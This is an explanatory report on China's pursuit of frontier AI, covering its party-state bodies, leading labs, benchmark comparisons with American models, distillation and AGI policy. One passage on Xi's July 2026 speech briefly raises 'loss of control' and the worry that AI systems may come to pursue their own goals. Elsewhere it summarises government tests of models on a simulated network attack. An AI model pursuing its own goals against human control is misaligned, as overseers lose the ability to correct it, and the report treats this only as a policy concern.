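# China and frontier AI models: state priorities, content rules and limits on computing power

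## Who makes decisions about AI in China, and what is a frontier model?

China and the United States are the two leading centres of artificial intelligence (AI). American companies make the most capable models. A larger group of Chinese companies competes with them, under a government that has treated AI as a national priority since 2017. Analysts disagree about whether that government wants the most capable systems or mainly useful ones that are widely used across the economy. They also disagree about whether Chinese companies could build the most capable systems with the chips they can get. These disagreements matter for American policy. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), for which he questioned a dozen specialists, Derek Thompson reports a common argument that the United States cannot slow AI development unless China does, and that China will not.

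### Frontier models, compute and open weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. As newer models raise that level, a model can be at the frontier in spring and behind it by autumn. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is an example from late 2026. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched in July 2026 to some alarm in Washington, is a Chinese model of the same general kind.

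Both are large language models. Each consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts; Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. In the first of two main stages, pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the standard score for this stage, the "loss", as a measure of how well the model compresses the information in text (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward good results, and the model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

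Training compute is the computing power used to train a model. Developers count it in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, or more loosely in chips. Outsiders usually have to estimate the figure for a given model, and their estimates are often too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (a one followed by 26 zeros). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported the disclosure and also described three newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Comparisons between countries therefore mostly cover the models companies have put on sale, which may be less advanced than the models they have internally.

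Running a finished model is called inference. Every answer uses some compute, and a popular service needs many chips at all hours. A company short of chips has to divide them between training its next model and serving its current users. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, expected the shortage to affect both. It might delay the next model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and slow the spread of its existing models through the economy.

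An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a public library of models, on 27 July 2026. Users may modify the model and run it on their own machines (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), though a model this large needs a lot of expensive hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their leading models, which customers use through the companies' servers. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by MERICS, a German research institute on China, calls "open weight" a more accurate term for models like Kimi K3 than the common "open source".

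Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI, so an official document that uses it doesn't necessarily refer to AGI.

### The Party, the ministries and the provinces

The party-state is the Chinese Communist Party together with the government bodies it directs. Formally, China has a cabinet, the State Council, with ministries beneath it. But real political power lies with the Party, according to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a mid-2026 map of the AI bureaucracy by Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington. The Party works through direct reporting lines and its own committees inside state organisations. Sheehan calls parts of his map informed speculation because outsiders can see so little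 of the internal politics.

The Politburo Standing Committee, headed by Xi Jinping, sits at the top. Below it, Party commissions set direction for whole fields of policy. The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party revived in 2023, does this for technology. Its director, Ding Xuexiang, is a member of the Standing Committee and executive vice premier on the State Council. Outsiders did not learn that Ding was director until June 2024, when the state news agency mentioned it in an account of a speech to scientists, as William Zheng reported in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*.

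The table follows Sheehan's account of the main bodies.

| Body | Its part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission (Party) | Strategic direction for science and technology |
| State Council | Major development plans, including the 2017 AI plan and AI Plus, the 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning; coordination of AI policy across ministries |
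| Ministry of Science and Technology | Serves as the office of the Party's science commission; funds large national projects |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses of AI, technical standards, testing |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding rules on AI, including the registration of public AI services |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | AI diplomacy |
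| Ministry of Public Security | Law enforcement side of AI regulation |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence; takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities |

The ministries, the CAC and the NDRC write almost all the regulations, while the bodies above them give direction and approval. The CAC has unusually direct access to the top leadership because it is also the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.

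The balance of power among these bodies has shifted several times. Singer and Sheehan describe the science ministry as the lead agency after the 2017 plan, and the CAC as dominant from 2020 to 2022, when the Party was reining in China's large technology companies. After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese leaders saw that their companies had fallen behind and gave the NDRC the task of coordinating AI policy, apparently without announcing it. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group, but he cannot confirm it.

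Chinese officials treat the order of signatures on official documents as a mark of rank. The NDRC signed the 2023 rules for generative AI second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. The order varies with the subject. When the CAC, NDRC and MIIT issued opinions on AI agents in May 2026, the research firm Trivium China listed them in that order. MIIT is first among the eight signatories of its plan for factories, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

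The foreign ministry has much less say at home than its visibility abroad suggests. It led the Chinese side at talks on AI with the United States in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation brought technical specialists to discuss safety, the Chinese diplomats had other priorities, and the talks stalled. According to Sheehan, the officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack power inside the Chinese system.

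Jernite, Chen and colleagues explain in *China's AI Policies* that provinces and cities cannot override national rules. But local governments have money and local leverage, and they compete for AI companies with subsidies and research parks. They also watch over the companies already based there. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's managers, and have told headhunters not to approach its staff.

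### The companies

Private companies build most of the models. In *China's Approach to AI*, Haiqing Yu (2026) sums up the government's relationship with these companies with an official slogan: the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show.

Three of the main developers are internet companies that were already large before language models existed. Alibaba, the online retailer, makes the Qwen models and runs the country's leading AI cloud service. Tencent owns WeChat, the messaging and payments app that almost everyone in China uses. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and its Doubao assistant had 168 million monthly users by MERICS's count. The other four are younger, and AI is their main business. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and became famous with its R1 model in January 2025. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, came out of a research group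 at Tsinghua University. Moonshot and MiniMax are start-ups that took investment from Alibaba.

More companies are developing large models in China than in the United States, at least among those that publish weights. Jernite and colleagues found that 15 organisations in China, 4 in the United States and 8 elsewhere had released an original open-weight model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. The count excludes American companies that don't release the weights of models that large.

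Huawei also makes models, but it matters most as the supplier of Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to chips from the American company Nvidia. Yu describes how procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance steer state-linked data centres towards Ascend and other domestic chips. In May 2026 state television showed Ding Xuexiang touring Huawei's normally secretive chip laboratory, according to Trivium China.

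The state has power over private companies because it owns shares in some, directly or through joint funds, and can punish them. During the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. But lobbying by Baidu, the search company, and public criticism from scholars helped soften the 2023 rules on generative AI before they took effect. The state also backs laboratories, chiefly the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose directors often speak in public about where AI is going.

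### How much weight a Chinese source carries

Because so much decision-making in Beijing is hidden, claims about its intentions rest heavily on texts. *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (The China Project, 2017) presents a ranking of these texts by Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, in which a text's authority depends on its issuer's place in the hierarchy. Speeches by top leaders, statements by ministry spokespeople and editorials in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, rank high. Articles by individual scholars rank well below them. The *Global Times*, a nationalist paper that foreign journalists like to quote as the voice of Beijing, has no real authority in this ranking. It is a commercial offshoot of the *People's Daily* and does not represent it.

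88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports* cautions that Miller's ranking dealt with foreign relations. For AI policy, it also helps to ask whether the text obliges anyone to act and whether its author is responsible for the subject.

A leader's speech has the most authority but usually the least detail. Xi's fullest remarks on AI used to come from Politburo study sessions, which are closed meetings where an expert lectures and Xi speaks, and outsiders saw only summaries. In July 2026 he spoke publicly at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and specialists examined the speech almost word by word in DigiChina's *Forum*. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS noticed Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI, but thought it unclear whether he shared foreign safety researchers' worry that AI systems may come to pursue their own goals. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia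 Group thought it significant that the speech gave safety a prominent place, because earlier remarks by leaders had tended to leave it to the end.

China has no single AI law, and most of the rules that legally bind companies are administrative measures from the CAC and other agencies. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that scholars have drafted general AI laws, but these drafts have no legal effect. Practice guides from TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, are only guidance. Foreign commentators often dismiss even the binding rules because the Party can ignore them, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) considers a mistake. Some clauses do deserve to be dismissed, such as an instruction for platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan consider too vague to enforce.

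Chinese government plans mainly bind officials. Government bodies must follow the Five-Year Plan, the country's main planning document, and central government money goes first to the projects it names. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) address every province and ministry, and leave each to adapt the programme to local conditions. Such a document is good evidence of what the leadership has chosen, but not of what will result.

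The day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, the Party's top theory journal published an essay that took a broad view of human control over AI, which included preserving human judgement. An essay in a Party journal is not binding, but it shows what the Party's editors find acceptable. Arcesati treated this one as a clue to the leadership's thinking, if one takes it at face value.

Foreign ministry statements are authoritative on China's diplomatic position but much less so on domestic AI policy, which other agencies write. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models and tighter limits on chip sales to China. A ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering". In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that nearly all the criticism in the official replies concerned Amodei's treatment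 of China and little of it concerned slowing down itself, although some observers had concluded that China was rejecting cooperation on safety.

Remarks by advisers and scientists are the hardest to interpret. They avoid contradicting the Party, and they sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But they have considerable freedom to speak on questions the leadership has not yet settled, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* treats their remarks on those questions as some indication of what they really think. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy, signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month halt to work on the largest models. His signature shows that a prominent scientist could hold that opinion openly, but it is not evidence of Beijing's position.

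### Three questions in one

Whether China is pursuing frontier AI involves three questions that need different evidence. Companies' models, research papers and spending show what they are doing now. Plans, budgets, rules and speeches show what the party-state has chosen. What China could do if its leaders decided to depends on chips, electricity, money and skilled people.

Chinese AI companies and Xi, the head of the Party, may have different goals for AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries.

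People conflate the questions partly because they call all of it "China", and partly because the Party's power over companies can make a company's ambition look like an order from above. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, goes furthest in this direction. It compares policy documents with the industry's behaviour and concludes that Beijing has joined frontier research and everyday applications in a single state-directed project, with roots in the 2017 plan. That conclusion fits the history poorly. Singer and Sheehan report that leaders in 2017 thought of AI mainly as particular applications such as facial recognition, and that DeepSeek's success in 2025 seems to have surprised them. This objection is weaker for the period after 2025, because a government can adopt a project it did not start.

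The evidence is also hard to interpret because a shortage of chips and a preference for smaller models can lead to the same behaviour. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese developers both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy focus. A Chinese company that releases a small, cheap model may be following the government's wish for wide use, or it may lack the chips for a bigger one. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, suspects that the shortage also shapes ideas, and that researchers with few chips and strong factories nearby tend to imagine AGI arriving through robots. If companies obtained many more chips, how they divided them between training larger models and serving more users would be better evidence of what they had wanted all along.

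## How close are Chinese models to the frontier?

Most estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. By several measures the gap narrowed in the first half of the year, and it looked smallest in July, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. American companies then released a series of stronger models, and by December the gap had widened again.

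### Scores in December 2026

The Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, combines many tests, mostly text-based and in English, into one score. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The table compares the main Chinese models with two American leaders, drawing on Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the early December ranking.

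| Model | Company | Place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 2 | 62 |
| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | 12 | 47 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 13 | 47 |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 15 | between 42 and 47 |
| GLM-5.4 | Zhipu | 16 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | below 20 | below 42 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places. Some of their cheaper models, such as GPT-6.2 Sol with 57 points, also beat every Chinese model. DeepSeek ranked low partly because V4.1 Flash is a small model and not the company's most capable design.

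Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 2 December and MiniMax released M4 the next day. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, about as many as Kimi K3, and uses 66 billion of them at a time. MiniMax (2026) calls M4 the most intelligent model it has trained. But the company concedes that M4 still trails the leading foreign models, Paul (2026) reports in *MiniMax unveils M4, claiming multimodal frontier-level AI built for constrained hardware*. MiniMax is already working on M4.1, but its head of developer relations would not promise that it will beat Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model already on sale, according to iFeng's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

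The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. In July, Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of web page code based on people's preferences, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90% (both results reported by The Decoder). The gap is even larger in work that a model must plan and carry out alone. On a test of autonomous research in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. Most of the other open-weight models scored below 10%.

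Huxiu reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index grew from 4 points in January to 12 in late October and 18 in early December. The January figure is hard to compare with the others because it comes from an older version of the index. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis switched to version 5, which gives more weight to non-public questions and bases 55% of the score on four complex tasks in which the model works as an agent.

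The scores of MiniMax's previous model, M3, show how much results depend on the version of the tests. On 8 June Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026) put it at 55 points. Eight days later, after an update to the tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model at 44, and on version 5 it scores 19. Part of the apparent fall since the start of the year therefore comes from harder tests, which revealed weaknesses that the old ones had missed. But the gap grew from 12 points to 18 within version 5, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

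### From points to months

Eighteen points is hard to interpret, so it helps to measure how long ago an American model first reached the score that a Chinese model has now. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many tests into one scale. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached about the same score at the end of March, so DeepSeek was eight months behind. This figure is rough, because DeepSeek's score has a margin of error of about three points either way. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points equal two or three months of progress.

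American companies have made every model at the frontier of this index since 2023. Over that period Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and Epoch AI found that the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, with the best closed ones and found that the open models had been an average of four months, or eight points, behind since January.

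Those two numbers are consistent only if progress at the frontier had sped up. At 14 points a year, eight points would take almost seven months. When American models improve faster, the same gap in ability equals fewer months, so the lag in months can shrink even though Chinese models are no closer in ability. The blogger thezvi wrote in his review *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now". He put K3 at least four months behind the best closed models, with six as his median guess.

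The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The gap was smaller for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which puts it six months behind. On hacking tasks, the closest American model was Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old.

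The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar result for hacking. It found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

Researchers also measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In software engineering, this length doubles roughly every four months, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks half as long, and one eight months behind can complete tasks a quarter as long.

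Governments have tested Chinese models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models completed it in six and seven of ten. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into.

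Some comparisons give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look very small. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%. Percentages like these depend on the scale and can hide a long delay. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 6% below Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model of late 2025, but was about eight months behind.

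A few analysts believe that China has already caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued this after the release of Kimi K3, which had scored above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* summarises his case that K3 overturned the usual estimate that China was six to eight months behind. That month's Artificial Analysis (2026) ranking supported him, placing K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5. But K3 did much less well in government tests, and no Chinese company kept pace with the American releases of the autumn. By late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might be as long as nine months.

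### Why the scores can mislead

A model's scores on public tests can improve more than its performance on real work, because the company trained it on similar problems or because the test questions accidentally ended up in its training data. CAISI checked for this by comparing scores on public tests with scores on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language.

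| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on PortBench, the private one. Zhipu had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Tuning to public tests is a likely reason for the wider gap. PortBench is also harder, which may contribute, because an easy test leaves little room for a stronger model to pull ahead.

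Developers can also raise a score by letting a model work longer. Thezvi points out that Moonshot ran all of K3's published tests at maximum effort, and that K3 typically produced much more text per answer than the American models did in similar tests.

Public rankings also leave out unreleased models, such as the three at Anthropic. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so this doesn't necessarily make the true gap larger. But the American companies already use their models heavily in research. According to Huxiu, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's model development tasks in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. At OpenAI, the AI agents working for each researcher did the equivalent of half a working day each day in May and 5.7 working days in October. If this speeds up research as much as it appears to, the American companies' next models may be further ahead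 than their current ones.

In other ways, the rankings understate how useful Chinese models are to many users. The Intelligence Index uses mainly English text, but a Chinese business may care more about how well a model works in Chinese. The index also doesn't count open weights as an advantage, though they let a customer keep private data in-house. Many jobs don't need the best model. Huxiu says Chinese companies remain strong in video generation, in small models that run on phones and other devices, and in industrial applications.

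Price used to be a large part of the Chinese companies' appeal. In April Artificial Analysis (2026) found that three Chinese models were comparable in intelligence to the leading closed models and cost between one-sixth and half as much. In July Kimi K3 cost about a third as much per task as Claude Fable 5. By December much of this advantage had gone. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points and cost $1.01 per test task, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4 scored lower and cost $3.68 and $5.08.

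A model with a low list price can still be expensive to use. MiniMax charges $3.10 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output from M4, compared with a median of $10 for comparable models. But M4 wrote about twice as much text as the median model to complete the tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*, so a task cost $1.74, more than with the stronger GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis lists M4 as a closed model for now because MiniMax has not released the weights.

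### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can give a company some of a competitor's abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them. A developer would typically proceed as follows:

1. It collects a large number of prompts, such as programming problems, in areas where its own model is weak.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. If the teacher shows its reasoning or the actions it takes, the developer saves those too.
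3. It throws out bad answers, for example programs that don't run.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the answers that remain.

The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's work during reinforcement learning. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in their terms of service.

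In April 2026 the United States accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models in this way, and Beijing denied it. The extent of any distillation is hard to establish from outside, because the internet now contains a lot of text written by American models, and a Chinese model can pick up their style without deliberate copying. Thezvi judges Kimi K3 to be "somewhat distilled" and thinks it is closer to the American models in post-training than in pretraining. This fits distillation, because a teacher model's answers are most useful in post-training, but a chip shortage could produce the same pattern by holding back pretraining.

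The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's poor results at exploiting software flaws. American companies block many hacking requests, so a model trained on their models' answers would have few good examples to learn from. This explanation is plausible but unproven. K3 was also far behind in advanced mathematics, where American companies have no safety reason to withhold answers, so it may just be weaker on the hardest problems.

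If the American leaders stopped advancing, a laboratory that relies on distillation would have difficulty improving its models, but probably not at once. It could keep learning from the models already on sale until its own were nearly as good at the tasks it had copied. After that it would have to find improvements itself. Filtering the teacher model's answers, by collecting several and keeping only the best, can make the student model a little better than the teacher. For larger gains the laboratory would need a bigger pretraining run or reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, both of which work without a teacher model but take a lot of compute. Such a laboratory would therefore find it easier to catch up with a leader that had stopped than to overtake it.

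Losing access to the American models they learn from would hurt Chinese laboratories sooner. Huxiu says this is already happening, as American companies guard against distillation and encrypt some outputs while the supply of Nvidia chips tightens. The gap widened that autumn, but this is weak evidence that lost access was the cause, because the strongest American companies all released new models in November. MiniMax also gained 28 points on the same version of the index between M3 in June and M4 in December. Nobody outside the company knows how much American models contributed to that gain. If they contributed little, Chinese laboratories could keep improving quickly without them.

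### What the founders want, and who pays

The leaders of several Chinese laboratories say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, described it as his company's goal in a 2024 interview with the Chinese media group 36Kr. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every mental task. Zhipu aims for a "fully self-training" model, which would take over much of the work that researchers now do to improve it.

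Some of the Chinese laboratories' talk about AGI may mean less than it appears to. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues visited the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July and wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that the laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Founders also have a commercial reason to talk about AGI, since it attracts investors and researchers. But the models are evidence of serious ambition. Moonshot and MiniMax each trained a model of more than 2.7 trillion parameters while chips were scarce, and a company that only wanted a cheap everyday assistant would have little reason to do that. The Wire China calls it a misconception that Chinese laboratories are not focused on the frontier, and says analysts wrongly inferred this from Beijing's emphasis on using AI for economic growth.

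That ambition is hard to fund. Graylin and colleagues report that text models and general assistants earn little in China, and that the laboratories increasingly depend on customers abroad. Zhipu's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, though it had doubled every year since 2022. In January 2026, Zhipu became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing in Hong Kong at a market value of $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. It also plans to list in Shanghai to raise more money.

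DeepSeek has also turned to outside investors. In the 2024 interview, Liang said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In October 2026, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in a round backed by Tencent, and possibly $15 billion by some reports, according to Peng (2026) in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. This would be one of the largest private funding rounds by any AI company. Graylin and colleagues say that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and they think its valuation rests partly on expected state support.

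Larger companies can pay for AI out of their other businesses. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years.

These are large sums, but American companies have far more to spend. The Stanford index put private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion, about 24 times the minimum size of DeepSeek's funding round. China also divides its money and chips among more competitors. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees this as a strength, contrasting three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese laboratories. The top-ranked Chinese laboratory did change several times in 2026, so the failure of one company would not set the country back far. But dividing chips among many companies is a disadvantage for training the largest models, because one company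 needs a great many chips for a single training run. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times as much as ByteDance's main AI research team has, and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek has.

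## What does the Chinese government want from AI?

Chinese leaders mainly want AI to raise economic growth and improve public services. They also want China to lead in AI research and depend less on foreign chips. Their plans contain far more commitments on using AI than on building the most capable models. Analysts disagree about whether the leaders also want AGI. The Chinese term that can mean AGI appears in few of the main national documents, usually in a single phrase with no deadline or funding attached.

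### The 2017 plan and the Politburo's 2023 phrase

The State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, and DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) provides the full text in English. According to the OECD's *NATIONAL NEW GENERATION AI PLAN*, the government wanted China to match its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields of AI by 2025 and become the "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. By 2030 it also wanted an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about €130 billion) and related industries worth ten times as much.

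None of these goals requires AGI. The plan does use the term, in a phrase about research on "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* treats this phrase as the start of an official AGI policy. But the essay is inconsistent, because it later states that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. Spending was also modest at the time. In a staged debate about whether China is racing to AGI, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, the "sceptic" puts the government's AI "megaproject" at only $300 million, which went to dozens of small research projects.

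Xi's interest in frontier research goes back at least to October 2018, when he led a Politburo study session on AI. He urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of the field and called AI a strategic lever for gaining the initiative in global scientific competition. He did not mention AGI by name. Jamestown argues that his remarks presupposed it, but he could have wanted China to lead in AI without having a particular end point in mind.

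At a meeting in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能 and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. ChinaTalk's sceptic says this was the first time China's top leaders had used the term, and offers two reasons to think they meant general-purpose AI. A couple of months later, an opinion article in the *People's Daily* referred to the meeting and explained the term as AI that can do many different tasks, the opposite of specialised AI. MIIT then included it in a funding round alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects' target was data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

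The article is useful evidence because Party media often explain a short official phrase after a big meeting. But an opinion article has less authority than an editorial, and this one reflects the thinking of mid-2023, when almost nobody in the Chinese leadership can have had much experience with large language models.

Local governments used the term more freely. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science and education ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which is supposed to build "general intelligent agents" with people's core cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power and look for new paths to general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province co-hosted a contest with more than 300 teams, and winners who set up locally could receive provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars. Shanghai followed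 in April 2025 with a programme that divided general AI into five subfields.

Much of this was ordinary industrial promotion under a fashionable name. ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that the details of the local policies mostly concern healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars. The Beijing institute is a better example of a public body that seeks AGI in the strong sense. Its work suggests that some Chinese officials don't expect AGI to come from larger language models alone.

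### Xi's 2025 study session and the AI Plus targets

Xi led another Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. He told his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. He asked for advances in basic theory, methods and tools, and for AI hardware and software that China controls itself. He also wanted companies to lead the work and to combine AI research closely with industry. Jamestown reads the session as tacitly endorsing the idea that AGI is within reach. The remarks show that Xi wants China to be strong at every level of the technology, from theory to chips, but a leader who had never thought much about AGI could equally have made them.

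DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang earlier that year. ChinaTalk's believer sees these meetings as serious state recognition. The sceptic replies that hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD had the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi. Li's meeting with Liang reportedly concerned the annual work report, in which the government promised wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers, but not support for AGI.

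In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on AI Plus, which cover science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. The main targets are for the use of "new-generation intelligent terminals, intelligent agents and other applications" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Terminals here are devices with AI built in, such as phones, computers and robots. Agents are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

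The wording does not specify whether the percentage refers to people, households or companies, or how capable the AI must be. A phone with a small built-in model would apparently count as much as an agent running on the country's best model. Officials could therefore meet the target without any progress at the frontier, although people are unlikely to keep using agents that often fail.

National targets like this one also appear in local plans. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026) repeats the national figure of 90% by 2030 for the same devices and agents. The city also sets its own target of a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

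The NDRC's measure for industry is different. It puts the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). China's target for 2027 concerns devices and agents, so this figure doesn't show that China has already passed it. The rate is also a poor measure of how extensively businesses use AI, since a factory with one AI camera might count as much as one that uses AI to plan all its production.

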